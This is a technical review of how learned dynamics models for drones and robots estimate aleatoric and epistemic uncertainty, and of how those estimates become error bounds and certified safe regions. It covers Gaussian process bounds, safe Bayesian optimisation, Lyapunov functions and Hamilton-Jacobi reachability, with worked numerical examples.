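An, Hou and Du (2025), in *Disentangling Uncertainties by Learning Compressed Data Representation*, use a network that takes a state, an action and a possible next state, and outputs a score near 1 if the data contain such a transition and near 0 if not. To make a prediction, they start with many random candidates for the next state, move them towards higher scores while adding some random noise, and keep those that pass a threshold. The spread of the candidates kept is the aleatoric estimate. If none are kept, the epistemic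 estimate is 1, its maximum. Otherwise it depends on how dense the data are nearby and how confident and stable the scores were.

An and colleagues' method can represent noise that does not follow a bell curve. For example, if a drone passing a gap between buildings is thrown either left or right, the method keeps both outcomes instead of averaging them into a straight path that the drone never takes.

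In the main test, a simulated robot wandered through a room recording temperatures. One region gave random readings, and the robot could not enter a hidden room. Each method had to identify both places. The scores below are the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen spot of the type it is looking for above a randomly chosen spot of another type, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Random readings (aleatoric) | Hidden room (epistemic) |
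|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.060 | 0.769 |
| Ensemble | 0.497 | 0.624 |
| Evidential network | 0.790 | 0.703 |
| An and colleagues | 0.888 | 0.998 |

(An evidential network is a single network that outputs both uncertainties directly.) An and colleagues note that many existing methods give only one figure for both kinds, which is a disadvantage in this test. The test also measured only whether a method could detect each kind, not how accurately it estimated the amount. The network learns which transitions occur but not how often, so a gust that appears once in the data may count as much as one that appears every minute. The spread of transitions alone is therefore not enough to estimate a failure probability.

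### A benchmark with known answers

Real datasets don't record how uncertain a prediction should be. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) therefore used partly artificial data. They kept the inputs of 13 real datasets and replaced the outputs with values from random functions, plus noise of a known size. Combining the 13 datasets with three families of functions, four patterns of noise and two patterns of missing data gave 312 tasks, and they ran each ten times.

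Since they knew how the functions had been generated, they could work out which functions were still plausible after a given sample. They defined the true epistemic uncertainty as the expected squared gap between the model's prediction and those plausible functions. It has two parts:

epistemic uncertainty = variance of the plausible functions + (their average − the model's prediction)²

If the plausible functions predict an average next speed of 10.1 m/s for the drone, with a variance of 0.01, and the model predicts 9.8 m/s, the epistemic uncertainty is the variance plus the squared gap between the two predictions, or 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. The larger part comes from the model's bias, which is its failure to make the best prediction possible from the data.

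Wizgall and colleagues compared 17 methods by rank correlation, which is 1 if a method ranks the inputs correctly by uncertainty and 0 if its ranking is unrelated to the correct one. The scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for noise but only from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty. The same two methods did best for both: a variational latent Gaussian process, which is an approximate Gaussian process, and SNGP-Het, a neural network with an approximate Gaussian process as its last layer. Part of the variation in scores arose because methods did better on functions like those they assume, and one of the three families of test functions was itself a Gaussian process. But the best and worst methods were the same for every family.

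SNGP-Het seems to work well partly because of *spectral normalisation*, a constraint that helps a network keep distant inputs apart. Without it, a network may map an unfamiliar state onto the same internal features as a familiar one, and no later layer can distinguish the two. A similar network without the constraint scored 0.38, compared with 0.65 for SNGP-Het, although their last layers also differed. Adding the constraint to four other methods that rely on a single network's features raised their scores by 0.10 to 0.11. It did not help ensembles, which estimate epistemic uncertainty from disagreement between their members.

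Every method tracked the variance of the plausible functions better than it tracked the full epistemic uncertainty, which also includes the method's own bias. The methods' estimates largely left out that bias.

The benchmark also measured how far the two estimates are *entangled*, meaning that they rise and fall together more than they should. Some correlation is expected, since noisy regions are harder to learn. The correlation between the true noise and the true variance of the plausible functions was 0.42. For the estimates, it was 0.36 with a standard ensemble, 0.46 with SNGP-Het and 0.57 with an evidential network. It reached 1.00 with one method based on decision trees, whose two outputs therefore ranked the inputs identically. If the model's bias is counted as part of the true model uncertainty, the true correlation is lower, so the estimates look more entangled. Low entanglement did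 not guarantee good estimates.

Researchers often test epistemic estimates by checking whether they flag unfamiliar data. Wizgall and colleagues trained models on white wines and tested how well they could pick out red ones. On all the wines, the methods' ranking closely matched the main benchmark. When they compared only red and white wines at equal distances from the training data, the ranking changed and ensembles ranked first, but even the best score was only 0.67. This matters for drones because a method that detects an unfamiliar speed may miss an unfamiliar combination of ordinary speeds and angles.

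The scores are of little use for judging safety margins. A certificate depends on the size of the error, but rank correlation would not change even if a method understated every error by a factor of ten. The tasks also involved single predictions, not a robot moving through a sequence of states.

### When the whole ensemble is wrong

Jiménez and colleagues explain why an ensemble's uncertainty estimates miss its bias. They trained an ensemble on a curve that wiggles rapidly with almost no noise on the left and is smooth but noisy on the right. The networks did not learn the wiggles, partly because of regularisation (penalties that stop a network from fitting every quirk in its data), and all fitted much the same smooth line on the left. Their agreement made the epistemic estimate low where the model was most wrong. The measurements there lay far from the line, so the noise estimate was high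 even though there was hardly any noise.

The training formula makes this predictable. The learned s² settles at the average squared miss, which is

true noise variance + (f(x) − μ(x))²

Suppose all three networks predict a speed of about 9.8 m/s for the drone, but the true average is 10.1 m/s and the true noise variance is 0.04. The networks' estimate of the noise variance is then 0.13, and their estimate of model uncertainty is close to zero. The drone's engineers would conclude from the low model uncertainty that they had little left to learn, even though the drone is about to exceed its speed limit of 10 m/s.

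More networks of the same type would not help, because they would share the same data, architecture and penalties. More data might help if there are too few measurements to outweigh the penalties. If the family of models cannot represent f, for example because the drag equation has the wrong form, the engineers need a different family.

Jiménez and colleagues also argue that disagreement within a standard ensemble shows only how much the training procedure varies, because the members differ in their starting weights and in the order in which they see the data. It does not show how the predictions would have changed if the data had turned out differently. To measure that, they drew 20 fresh datasets and trained ten networks on each. The ensemble's estimate was smaller than the true spread, as were the estimates from the other methods they tried, including ensembles in which each network receives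 a different resampling of the data.

This second kind of variation matters for certificates because their confidence level is a probability over the random draw of the data. Wizgall and colleagues use a slightly different measure, which treats the dataset as fixed and averages over the functions that could have produced it. They reason that an engineer has only one dataset and wants to know what remains uncertain given that dataset. Current estimates are incomplete by either measure.

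Jiménez and colleagues advise treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty in safety-critical work as lower bounds, and checking for bias separately with held-out data or expert knowledge. Such estimates are therefore not enough for a certificate, which requires an upper bound.

### Objections to the split itself

Some critics doubt that better estimators would solve the problem. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, write mainly about chatbots but draw on much simpler cases, and conclude that the two kinds of uncertainty "cannot be split exactly". One of their reasons is that researchers define epistemic uncertainty in conflicting ways. Suppose the data have ruled out all but two models, and these make opposite predictions. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between the models, but almost zero if it means the number of models that remain.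 A safety proof should use disagreement, because the reachable set has to include what happens under both models.

Another reason comes from a 2024 benchmark by Mucsányi and others, cited by Kirchhof and colleagues, in which the two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across many methods. The newer benchmark, which Mucsányi also worked on, allowed for the correlation that the two estimates should have, and it found much weaker correlations for most methods. It weakens the claim that entanglement is unavoidable in models that predict numbers, such as a drone's next speed, but it doesn't settle the matter for classifiers, which it didn't cover.

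Their most fundamental reason is that anyone who is unsure about f is also unsure about the noise. If a drone has been in a state only once and moved further than expected, the engineers can't tell whether f is larger there or a gust hit it. They need repeated or neighbouring measurements to tell, and where those are missing, the noise estimate is as doubtful as the model. This seems right, and it means that the split is least reliable at the edge of the explored region, where engineers would most like to use it. Kirchhof and colleagues still consider the terms useful for conveying what an estimate is for, and for choosing what data to collect.

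Bickford Smith and colleagues go further in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), arguing that two categories are too few. Researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for at least four things: how uncertain a model's prediction is, how far that uncertainty would fall with more data, how well the prediction matches reality, and how scattered the real outcomes are. These can differ: a model can be very sure of a prediction and still be wrong, as the ensemble in the previous example was.

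One proposal is to calculate how much uncertainty a specific plan for collecting data would remove, instead of labelling the uncertainty as model uncertainty or randomness. The result depends on how serious different errors are, which learning method is used and how the data are gathered. Data gathering matters a great deal for safe learning. If a drone is allowed to fly only at low speed, even endless flights may leave its behaviour at 10 m/s uncertain. Faster flights could in principle reduce that uncertainty, but the drone isn't allowed to make them.

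Bickford Smith and colleagues also tested a popular epistemic score on very simple models that were certain to converge to the truth given unlimited data. With few data, the score poorly estimated how much uncertainty would eventually disappear, because it relies on simulating future measurements from the model itself. In the same tests, it better estimated how much information the next measurement would provide about the model's parameters. That may explain why such scores work well for choosing where to measure next, even though they are unreliable estimates of how much can ever be learned.

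### Does a certificate need a faithful split?

Much of this criticism can be answered, because a certificate needs only an upper limit on the gap between the model and f that holds throughout the region with the stated confidence. It does not need an exact division of the uncertainty. If some noise is counted in the limit and makes it too high, the certified domain is smaller than necessary but still safe.

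Underestimating the model error is more dangerous than overestimating it. In the system from the previous section, the safe interval extends 2 − 5e on either side of zero. Suppose the model error can be as large as 0.2, so the system is safe up to 1.0. If the engineers put the error at 0.25, they certify only up to 0.75 and leave out some safe states. If they put it at 0.1, they certify up to 1.5. From there, an outward force of 0.2 and a noise of 0.1 push the state to 1.6, outside the certified interval, even with the controller pushing back at full force.

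The reply does not explain where a valid limit comes from. Engineers usually set one by multiplying the estimated standard deviation by a confidence factor, or by calibrating against held-out data. But when the three networks predicted 9.79, 9.80 and 9.81 m/s and the truth was 10.1, the standard deviation of their predictions was 0.008, so the factor would have to be about 37 to cover the error. Held-out measurements from similar states would expose this error, but not a similar one in states the drone has yet to visit.

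A valid limit also doesn't show how much it could shrink with more data. If a model's bias is counted as noise, engineers will stop measuring too early.

This mislabelling can make the certificate wrong, because a constant error adds up over many steps, as the hovering drone's bias did. Engineers who certify a small failure probability by relying on noise to partly cancel out need to be sure that the errors they labelled as noise are actually random.

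## What turns an uncertainty estimate into a bound that a certificate can rest on?

Engineers can turn the standard deviation from a Gaussian process or an ensemble into a valid error bound in several ways, but each requires an assumption about f, the noise or future operation that the data alone can't confirm. The most common way is to multiply the standard deviation by a factor β. The theory for choosing β is sound, but it depends on a constant that engineers rarely know, so many have picked a round number such as 2. In experiments, this led to unsafe trials.

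### Why two standard deviations are not a guarantee

The interval μ ± 2σ is not a 95 per cent guarantee, even though about 95 per cent of a bell curve lies within two standard deviations (σ) of its average (μ). *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons.

The variance describes one state at a time, but a safety filter needs a bound that holds at every state it may check and after every new measurement. If the errors at 100 states were independent, and each had a 95 per cent chance of lying within the bound, the chance that all of them did would be 0.6 per cent. Errors at neighbouring states are usually similar, so the actual chance is higher, though still below 95 per cent.

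The other reason is that the two probabilities refer to different things. A Gaussian process treats f as a random draw from the functions that its kernel makes plausible, and the 95 per cent is a share of those draws. But a drone has only one f. The noise in the data is what varies, so engineers need a bound that would hold for the true f in at least a fraction 1 − δ of the datasets they might have collected.

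### A bound for Gaussian processes

The bound that researchers use most often in analysing safe optimisation comes from a 2017 theorem by Chowdhury and Gopalan. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every x and after every measurement,

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x), where β = B + R√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

Here μ and σ are the posterior mean and standard deviation, and the other symbols have these meanings:

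- B limits the complexity of f. It is an upper limit on a quantity called the RKHS norm, which is larger for functions that are tall or change abruptly. With the kernel from the previous section, a function that drops from 1 to −1 over one length scale has a norm of at least 2.25. If it does so over a tenth of a length scale, its norm is at least 20.
- R limits the noise, which must average zero and be no more prone to extreme values than a bell curve with standard deviation R.
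- γ is the information gain, the most that this number of measurements could reveal about f. It grows with every measurement, but more and more slowly.

If B = 1, R = 0.1, γ = 10 and δ = 0.01, then ln(1/δ) is 4.6, the square root is 5.59, and β is 1 + 0.559, or about 1.56. Lowering δ to one in a million, for far more confidence, raises β only to 1.70. Doubling B instead raises β to 2.56, so an error in B matters much more.

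A β of 1.56 looks modest, but the theorem requires engineers to calculate σ as if the noise variance were at least 1. With R = 0.1 the true variance is at most 0.01, so σ comes out much larger than it needs to be. Jagdt, Menn and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features*, state a version that avoids this. If engineers calculate σ with a noise standard deviation of R, it becomes

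β = B + √(2(g + ln(1/δ)))

where g is the information gained from the measurements they actually took.

Noise that averages zero and never exceeds some limit meets the condition with R equal to that limit, as Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) note in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*. If gusts average zero and add at most 0.2 m/s in either direction, engineers can set R to 0.2 without knowing anything else about their distribution. The resulting bound is looser than it needs to be if most gusts are much weaker than the strongest one.

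### How noise slows the learning of f

The system from the earlier sections shows what such a bound does to a certificate:

next x = 1.2x + u + d + w

The force d is constant but unknown, and w is noise. The engineers know x and u, so they can subtract them from the next state and obtain d + w, which is one noisy measurement of the force per step. Suppose they know in advance that the force is at most 1 in either direction. For a function that is the same everywhere, B can simply be that limit, so B = 1. With δ = 0.01, the second formula gives these bounds on the model error and these limits of the certified interval on either side of zero:

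| Measurements | Model error, noise up to 0.1 | Certified up to | Model error, noise up to 0.2 | Certified up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.159 | 1.21 | 0.305 | no interval |
| 100 | 0.053 | 1.74 | 0.103 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 1.91 | 0.034 | 1.33 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.50 |

Doubling the noise shortens the interval in two ways. The controller has to counteract stronger pushes, which shortens the interval by 0.5 however much data there is. The noise also makes the force harder to estimate, so the bound on the model error roughly doubles for the same number of measurements. The engineers can reverse this second effect by taking four times as many measurements.

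The values of β used for the table range from 4.8 to 5.6. β rises slowly as data accumulate because g rises, but σ falls faster, so the bound still shrinks.

### Bounds from a limit on how fast f can change

A *Lipschitz constant* L is a limit on how much f can change per unit of change in its input. For the drone with the unweighed parcel, engineers can calculate L from physics. One extra newton of thrust for 0.1 seconds changes the next speed by 0.1/m, which is at most about 0.13 m/s because the mass m is at least 0.75 kg.

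With L and a limit E on the noise, engineers can turn each measurement into a bound on f at other thrusts. If the drone reached a speed y at one thrust, then its average speed at a thrust D newtons away lies within E + L × D of y. With gusts of up to 0.2 m/s and a thrust 2 newtons away, this margin is 0.2 + 0.27, or 0.47 m/s. Each measurement gives a range, and f must lie in all of them, so engineers keep only the overlap. The result is certain if L and E are correct, and it needs neither a kernel nor B.

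The bound is loose far from the data. L has to cover the steepest part of f, so the bound is too cautious everywhere else. The bound also requires a lot of data when there are many state variables. To halve the distance from every state to the nearest measurement, engineers need about four times as many measurements with two variables and 64 times as many with six.

### Ruling out models that contradict the data

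If engineers trust the form of their equation, they can bound its unknown parameters instead. They start with every mass the drone could have and discard those that could not have produced the measurements under any permitted gust.

Suppose the drone starts from rest and applies 5 newtons for 0.1 seconds. Its speed afterwards averages 0.5/m m/s, where m is its mass in kilograms, and gusts add or remove at most 0.2 m/s. In one trial it reaches 0.65 m/s, so the average must be at least 0.45 m/s and the mass at most 1.11 kg. In another it reaches only 0.32 m/s, so the average is at most 0.52 m/s and the mass at least 0.96 kg. The two trials narrow the range of possible masses from 0.75 to 1.25 kg down to 0.96 to 1.11 kg, less than a third of its original width.

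The method depends on the limit the engineers set for the gusts. If they had set it at 0.1 m/s, the first trial would have ruled out any mass above 0.91 kg, including the true one if the drone weighs 1 kg. They would have had no sign of the error until the second trial, whose result no remaining mass could explain. A limit that is too high is safe but rules out fewer masses. At 0.4 m/s, the first trial would not have ruled out any mass in the range. Measurements also narrow the range only when a gust is strong, so many calm flights may narrow it very little.

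Prajapat and colleagues extend this approach to functions that a few numbers cannot describe. They draw many random functions from the Gaussian process and later discard those that new data contradict. Their theorem states how many draws they need for at least one to lie within a chosen tolerance of f everywhere, with probability 1 − δ:

number of draws ≥ ln(δ/2) / ln(1 − e^−(C + φ))

C depends on the data and grows with the square of B, while φ grows as the tolerance tightens. With δ = 0.01, the method needs 784 draws if C + φ is 5 and about 117,000 if it is 10. It therefore still depends on B, and a cautiously large B soon makes it impractical.

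### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* sets the bound using the model's errors on recorded transitions held back from training. Engineers compare each of these transitions with the model's prediction and sort the errors from smallest to largest. With n held-out transitions and a target probability of 1 − α, the bound is the error with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For 99 transitions and a target of 95 per cent, it is the 95th smallest error.

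If the next transition comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 95 per cent chance of being among the lowest 95. This holds for any model and any noise distribution. Engineers can also divide each error by the model's own σ before sorting, which gives a calibrated multiplier to replace a guessed β.

A higher target probability requires more held-out transitions: at least 19 for 95 per cent, 99 for 99 per cent and 999 for 99.9 per cent. The assumption that held-out and future transitions come from the same source is harder to satisfy, because a drone that expands its domain goes to new states on purpose, and even a small change to its controller alters which states it visits.

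The probability is also an average over states. If a drone spends 5 per cent of its time at high speed, the bound could fail every time it flies fast and still meet a 95 per cent target. Since the held-out errors contain noise, the bound covers model error and gusts together, so it has the drawbacks of any merged estimate. Researchers nevertheless use the method in safety filters based on neural networks.

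Prajapat and colleagues also object that conformal bounds on predictions of whole trajectories are typically available only after the system has run, which limits their use where safety is critical.

### What happens when engineers guess the constant

Fiedler and colleagues tested the consequences of guessing in *safe Bayesian optimisation*, a way of tuning a controller on real hardware. Each trial runs the controller with one setting and returns a noisy score, and no trial may use a setting whose true score is below a safety threshold. Here f gives the score for each setting instead of the motion of a drone, but the bound is the same. The best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, starts from a setting that engineers know is safe and tries others only when its bounds show they are safe too.

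SafeOpt's safety proof requires a valid β. Fiedler and colleagues knew of no implementation that used a valid β, and found that published versions had fixed it at 2, 3 or 4, so the proof does not apply to those versions.

They first checked the bound with β = 2. They generated 100 functions with a norm of 10 and drew 10,000 noisy datasets from each. On average, the function went outside the bounds at some point in the range for 2,727 of its 10,000 datasets. The standard deviation between functions was 3,882, so the bound's reliability depended heavily on the function. The test was demanding because all the measurements came from a quarter of the range over which they checked the bound, but expanding the safe domain requires a bound that also holds away from the data.

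They then ran the algorithm itself 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, again with a norm of 10. The last row of the table shows LoSBO, their own algorithm, which doesn't use B for safety. All figures are percentages, and the final score is how much of the gap between the safety threshold and the best possible score the algorithm closed.

| Version | Runs with an unsafe trial | The same, for the worst function | Runs that never got started | Final score |
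|---|---|---|---|---|
| β fixed at 2 | 3.95 | 28.62 | 1.93 | 88.75 |
| B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.86 | 13.38 | 3.16 | 88.76 |
| B = 10 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 30.40 | 82.45 |
| B = 20 (too high) | 0 | 0 | 68.34 | 76.69 |
| LoSBO | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 90.90 |

The column for the worst function matters most, because an engineer tunes one machine and can't know beforehand whether its function is easy or difficult. Even with the correct B, the bound was looser than necessary. It allowed for failure in 1 per cent of runs, and none of a million runs failed, but almost a third never got started.

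A correct B is not sufficient either, because the kernel has to suit f as well. When the team made the length scale four times too long, unsafe trials occurred again. (The paper reports them in 12.57 per cent of all runs but in only 943 of 10,000 runs for the worst function, and both figures can't be right.)

### Why B is so hard to know

Measurements alone can only show that B is at least a certain size. The function with the smallest norm that fits a finite set of exact measurements never has a larger norm than f, and f might have a sharp spike between two measurements. Prior knowledge doesn't help much. Fiedler and colleagues went through the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that would let an engineer turn knowledge of a machine into a number for B.

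Choosing a very high value does not solve the problem, as the row for B = 20 shows, and engineers cannot tell what would count as very high. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure the practical safety of algorithms like SafeOpt while they depend on this constant. This conclusion seems right for tasks where no failure is acceptable and testing beforehand is impossible.

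LoSBO relies on a Lipschitz constant and a limit on the noise instead. After a trial with a measured score y, it accepts another setting at distance D as safe only if

y − E − L × D ≥ safety threshold

If L and E are correct, the true score there cannot be below the threshold, and no failure probability is involved. The Gaussian process is used only to choose which safe setting to try next, so a poor β can slow the search but can't make it unsafe. The algorithm isn't guaranteed to find the best setting, although it scored highest in the experiments.

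Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers can interpret L, a limit on a rate of change, much more easily than B. Their results don't show that L is easier to obtain, because they calculated it from the true function and added 10 per cent. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, reply that L is usually unknown too and about as hard to estimate as B. In their example, each state of a system is *a* times the previous one. The system settles if *a* is 0.9999 and runs away if *a* is 1.0001, so a tiny change in the setting can change the score enormously.

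Both sides have a point, and which constant is easier to defend probably depends on what f describes. If f is the motion of a drone over a tenth of a second, the drone's mass and motors limit how fast f can change. Engineers have much less basis for setting such a limit when f is a score for a whole flight, because small differences can build up over many steps.

### Estimating B from data

Another response is to keep B and estimate it. *PACSBO* (2024), an early attempt, estimated B during the optimisation. Tokmak and colleagues went further and proved that the resulting algorithm is safe, under an assumption about how f compares with randomly generated functions. Their method generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far, calculates the norm of each, discards some of the largest norms and uses the largest remaining norm as B.

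Tokmak and colleagues tested the estimate on 200 functions with known norms, and it was too low for only two. On a real pendulum, the algorithm improved the balancing controller over 30 trials, all of them safe. But the theorem assumes that the norm of the true f comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. They acknowledge that no one can sample from nature's distribution and that the assumption amounts to a prior belief about f. The test functions were also sums of randomly placed kernels, much like the random functions, so the test is little evidence of how well the estimate would work for a machine that behaves differently.

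The guarantee is also fairly weak at the settings they used. We can be 99 per cent confident that the probability of B being high enough is at least 90 per cent. After allowing for δ = 0.01, the probability that every trial is safe is at least 89 per cent.

In *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) estimate B without random functions. They measure f on finer and finer grids and calculate the norm of the simplest function through each set of points. As the grid gets finer, this norm rises towards the norm of f, and for many common kernels theory describes how the gap shrinks. They fit that pattern to the norms from the first few grids and extrapolate.

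For one sine wave with a true norm of 21.192, one of the two algorithms estimated 21.190 and the other, which is designed to give an upper bound, estimated 21.288. The second algorithm's estimate was at or above the true norm in 15 of the 16 cases where the true norm could be calculated, and 0.00007 below it in the other.

Wenzel and colleagues also applied the method to a controller for a chemical reactor. The original controller solves an optimisation problem at every step, which can take too long, so engineers replace it with a fast approximation and need to bound the approximation's error. With the estimated norm of 46 and an approximation fitted to 50 points, the error bound held at all 10,000 points they checked.

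The method suits this task because engineers can query the original controller anywhere, safely and without noise. Its theory covers the limit of an infinitely fine grid, so a bound from finitely many points is still partly heuristic. It also needs dense grids, with up to 513 points for one variable and 6,561 for two. To apply it to an unknown drone, engineers would first have to fly the drone throughout the region they want to certify.

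### Making the bounds cheaper to compute

Even with a valid B, exact Gaussian processes are slow on large datasets. According to Jagdt and colleagues, none of the earlier, faster approximations came with a bound that holds at every state, and their August 2026 paper supplies one.

They approximate the kernel with a fixed set of sine and cosine waves, which they call deterministic trigonometric features. The model of f is then a weighted sum of M waves, and training only has to estimate M weights, however many measurements there are. An older method picks the frequencies of the waves at random. Jagdt and colleagues space them evenly and leave out the highest ones, which lets them calculate how much the missing waves could contribute to f. The bound becomes

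|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ error from the missing waves + βσ(x)

with a slightly larger β, because the missing waves also distort the fit. Both additions shrink towards zero as the number of waves grows.

Adding a measurement to the N already in an exact Gaussian process takes a number of operations that grows with N². In the new model, which uses M waves, that number grows with M². For each evaluation while fitting the kernel, the number of operations grows with N³ and M³ respectively. With 5,000 measurements and 500 waves, the new model would need roughly 100 times fewer operations per update and 1,000 times fewer per evaluation. With fewer measurements than waves, the exact process needs fewer operations.

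Jagdt and colleagues tested the model on a simulated pendulum that explored its surroundings while staying safe. In their plots, the average runtime per control step over 100 runs hardly changed with the amount of initial data, whereas the exact version's runtime grew. The model was faster than the exact version for large datasets, but its runtimes varied more from run to run because the number of waves depended on the fitted kernel. It learned about as much from exploring as the exact version did.

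The test was easy. The pendulum weighed 0.150 kg and the initial model assumed 0.149 kg, so most of the error to be learned came from the model's straight-line approximation of gravity. The pendulum also had only three state variables and inputs in total, far fewer than a full model of a drone, and the number of waves multiplies with each one added.

The bound also requires B. In the pendulum test, the team estimated B beforehand from noise-free samples of the model's error, which are available in simulation but not from a real machine.

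## How is a safe region computed when model error and noise both have bounds?

Engineers have three main ways to turn an error bound into a certified region. They can find a region where an energy-like function always decreases, solve a game against the worst disturbance the bound allows, or replan at every step and accept only plans that end in a set known to be safe. Each method has to withstand the largest model error the bound allows. The best-known versions of the first two assume that nothing random acts on the system itself, so engineers have to add a limit on random disturbances, such as gusts, by hand. Recent versions of the replanning method hold each possible model fixed over a whole plan and let only the noise change from step to step.

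### Energy that must always fall

A marble in a bowl loses energy until it rests at the bottom. A *Lyapunov function* v extends this idea to other systems. It is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. For mechanical systems, the total energy is often a good choice. The states where v is at most some level c form a *level set*. If every step from these states lowers v, the system never leaves the set and eventually reaches the target.

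Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, apply this test to a model with an error bound. The true next state lies within βσ of the Gaussian process's prediction. If v changes by at most L_v per unit of distance, the certificate requires

v(predicted next state) + L_v × βσ < v(present state)

at every state in the level set. The certified region is the largest level set that passes. A single failing state limits the whole region, because any larger level set would contain it. A forerunner, *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016), learned such a region from experiments without leaving it. Berkenkamp and colleagues also improve the controller as they go, which can enlarge the region further.

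The example system from the earlier sections shows how the test works:

next x = 1.2x + u + d + w

Let v = |x| be the distance from zero. We leave out the noise w for now. Far from zero, the controller pushes back with its full force of 0.5, so the worst next distance is 1.2v − 0.5 + e, where e is the bound on the unknown force d. This is less than v when v is below 2.5 − 5e. With e = 0.2, the certified region extends to 1.5 on either side of zero.

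Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that the motion is deterministic and that only the measurements are noisy. Noise therefore makes the model harder to learn, but no gust ever pushes the system. Engineers could allow for gusts of up to 0.1 by adding L_v × 0.1 to the left-hand side of the test, which brings the limit down to 1.0. But v then no longer falls everywhere, because within 0.3 of zero the force and a gust together can push the state outwards. The certificate can promise only that the system settles within 0.3 of zero. (The unknown force alone causes the same problem within 0.2 of zero. Berkenkamp and colleagues' theory takes the fall in v as given inside the initial safe set.)

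### Checking the states between grid points

No computer can test infinitely many states one by one, so Berkenkamp and colleagues test a grid of states and demand a larger fall at each. If every state lies within a distance τ of a grid point, the worst next value of v must be below the present value by more than

(L_v L_f (L_π + 1) + L_v) × τ

Here L_f limits how fast the system's behaviour can change as the state or command varies, and L_π limits how fast the controller's command can change as the state varies. The margin covers any change that could occur between grid points.

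In the example, suppose the controller applies u = −1.2x until it reaches its maximum force. Then L_v is 1, L_f and L_π are both 1.2, and the factor in front of τ is 3.64. With grid points 0.02 apart, τ is 0.01 and the margin is 0.036. Without gusts, this margin reduces the certified limit from 1.5 to 1.32. A grid ten times finer raises the limit to 1.48. A controller that reacts more abruptly has a larger L_π and needs a finer grid.

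### The pendulum experiment

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested their method by balancing a simulated pendulum upright. The motor was too weak to bring the pendulum back once it leaned beyond a certain angle. The starting model was a linear approximation with too low a mass and no friction, and a controller designed for that model was safe only in a small region. The team replaced that controller with a neural network that had two hidden layers of 32 units. They used the new controller's expected future cost as v, which falls along the pendulum's path if every state away from the target has a positive cost.

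After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown and still lay inside the true one. The pendulum never fell during learning, and the final controller balanced it much better than the first.

The experiment lacked the full guarantee because the team fixed β at 2 to speed up learning, the same shortcut that led to unsafe trials in experiments by Fiedler and colleagues. The result shows that the method can work on a simple system, but it provides little evidence of how often the certificate would be wrong.

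Another limitation is that the basic test checks only whether the system returns to its target. A drone could pass it and still hit a wall on the way back. Engineers must also shrink the level set until it fits inside the safety limits, and if its shape matches those limits poorly, this excludes many safe states.

### A game against the worst disturbance

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* computes the safe region from the system's limits instead of a target. Engineers define a clearance for every state, such as the distance to the wall. They then compute a safety function V, which gives the smallest clearance the system will ever have from that state if the controller does its best against the worst disturbance at every moment. The safe set contains every state where V is zero or more.

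For example, the drone with the unweighed parcel might be flying at 10 m/s in still air, 15 metres from the wall. The opponent would choose the heaviest mass, for which the drone needs 11 metres to stop, so V is 4 metres. At 5 metres, a collision is unavoidable, so V is negative.

Most systems have no such simple formula, so engineers compute V on a grid. They begin with the present clearance and work backwards in time. At each grid state they look for the command that does most to raise V, against the disturbance that does most to lower it. Wherever even the best command cannot stop V from falling, they reduce V, and they repeat this until it no longer changes. Every state then satisfies

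max over commands, min over disturbances, of (rate of change of V) ≥ 0

Apart from numerical error, the computed region is the largest set in which any controller could guarantee safety under the given bound. The learned controller can apply any command inside this set, and a safe command overrides it only at the edge.

The range of disturbances the opponent can choose from has to come from data. Akametalu and others proposed learning it with a Gaussian process in 2014, and *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* consolidated that work. Engineers start with a rough physical model and record the gap between the acceleration it predicts and the one they measure. They fit a Gaussian process to this gap as a function d(x) of the state. At each grid state, the opponent may choose any value within z standard deviations of the mean. For a single disturbance,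 z = 1.96 gives a 95 per cent chance that the true value lies in the range at that state, but this probability does not apply to all states jointly.

### Checking the bound during flight

Recomputing V typically takes seconds or minutes, and new measurements may contradict the bound before it finishes. The framework therefore checks the bound between updates, using a theorem that shows the system can sometimes remain safe even when the bound is violated.

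The theorem shows that the bound needs to be right only along one contour of V between its current value and zero. For example, if V is 4 now, it must pass through 2 before reaching zero. If the bound is right at every state where V equals 2, the safe controller can keep V from falling below 2, however wrong the bound is elsewhere. A global check estimates the probability that such a contour exists. This takes a lot of computation, and the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 sampled states at once.

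A local check is much faster because it considers only the drone's present state. Suppose the stored range for the unexplained acceleration is ±0.196 m/s², based on a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. New measurements move the mean to 0.15 and reduce the standard deviation to 0.05. The chance that the true value lies in the stored range falls from 95 per cent to 82. If the mean had moved to 0.25, the chance would be 14 per cent. When the chance drops below a chosen threshold, the safe controller takes over until the measurements match the model again. The local check is a weaker safeguard because it makes a fall in V unlikely at that moment but does not guarantee safety for all time.

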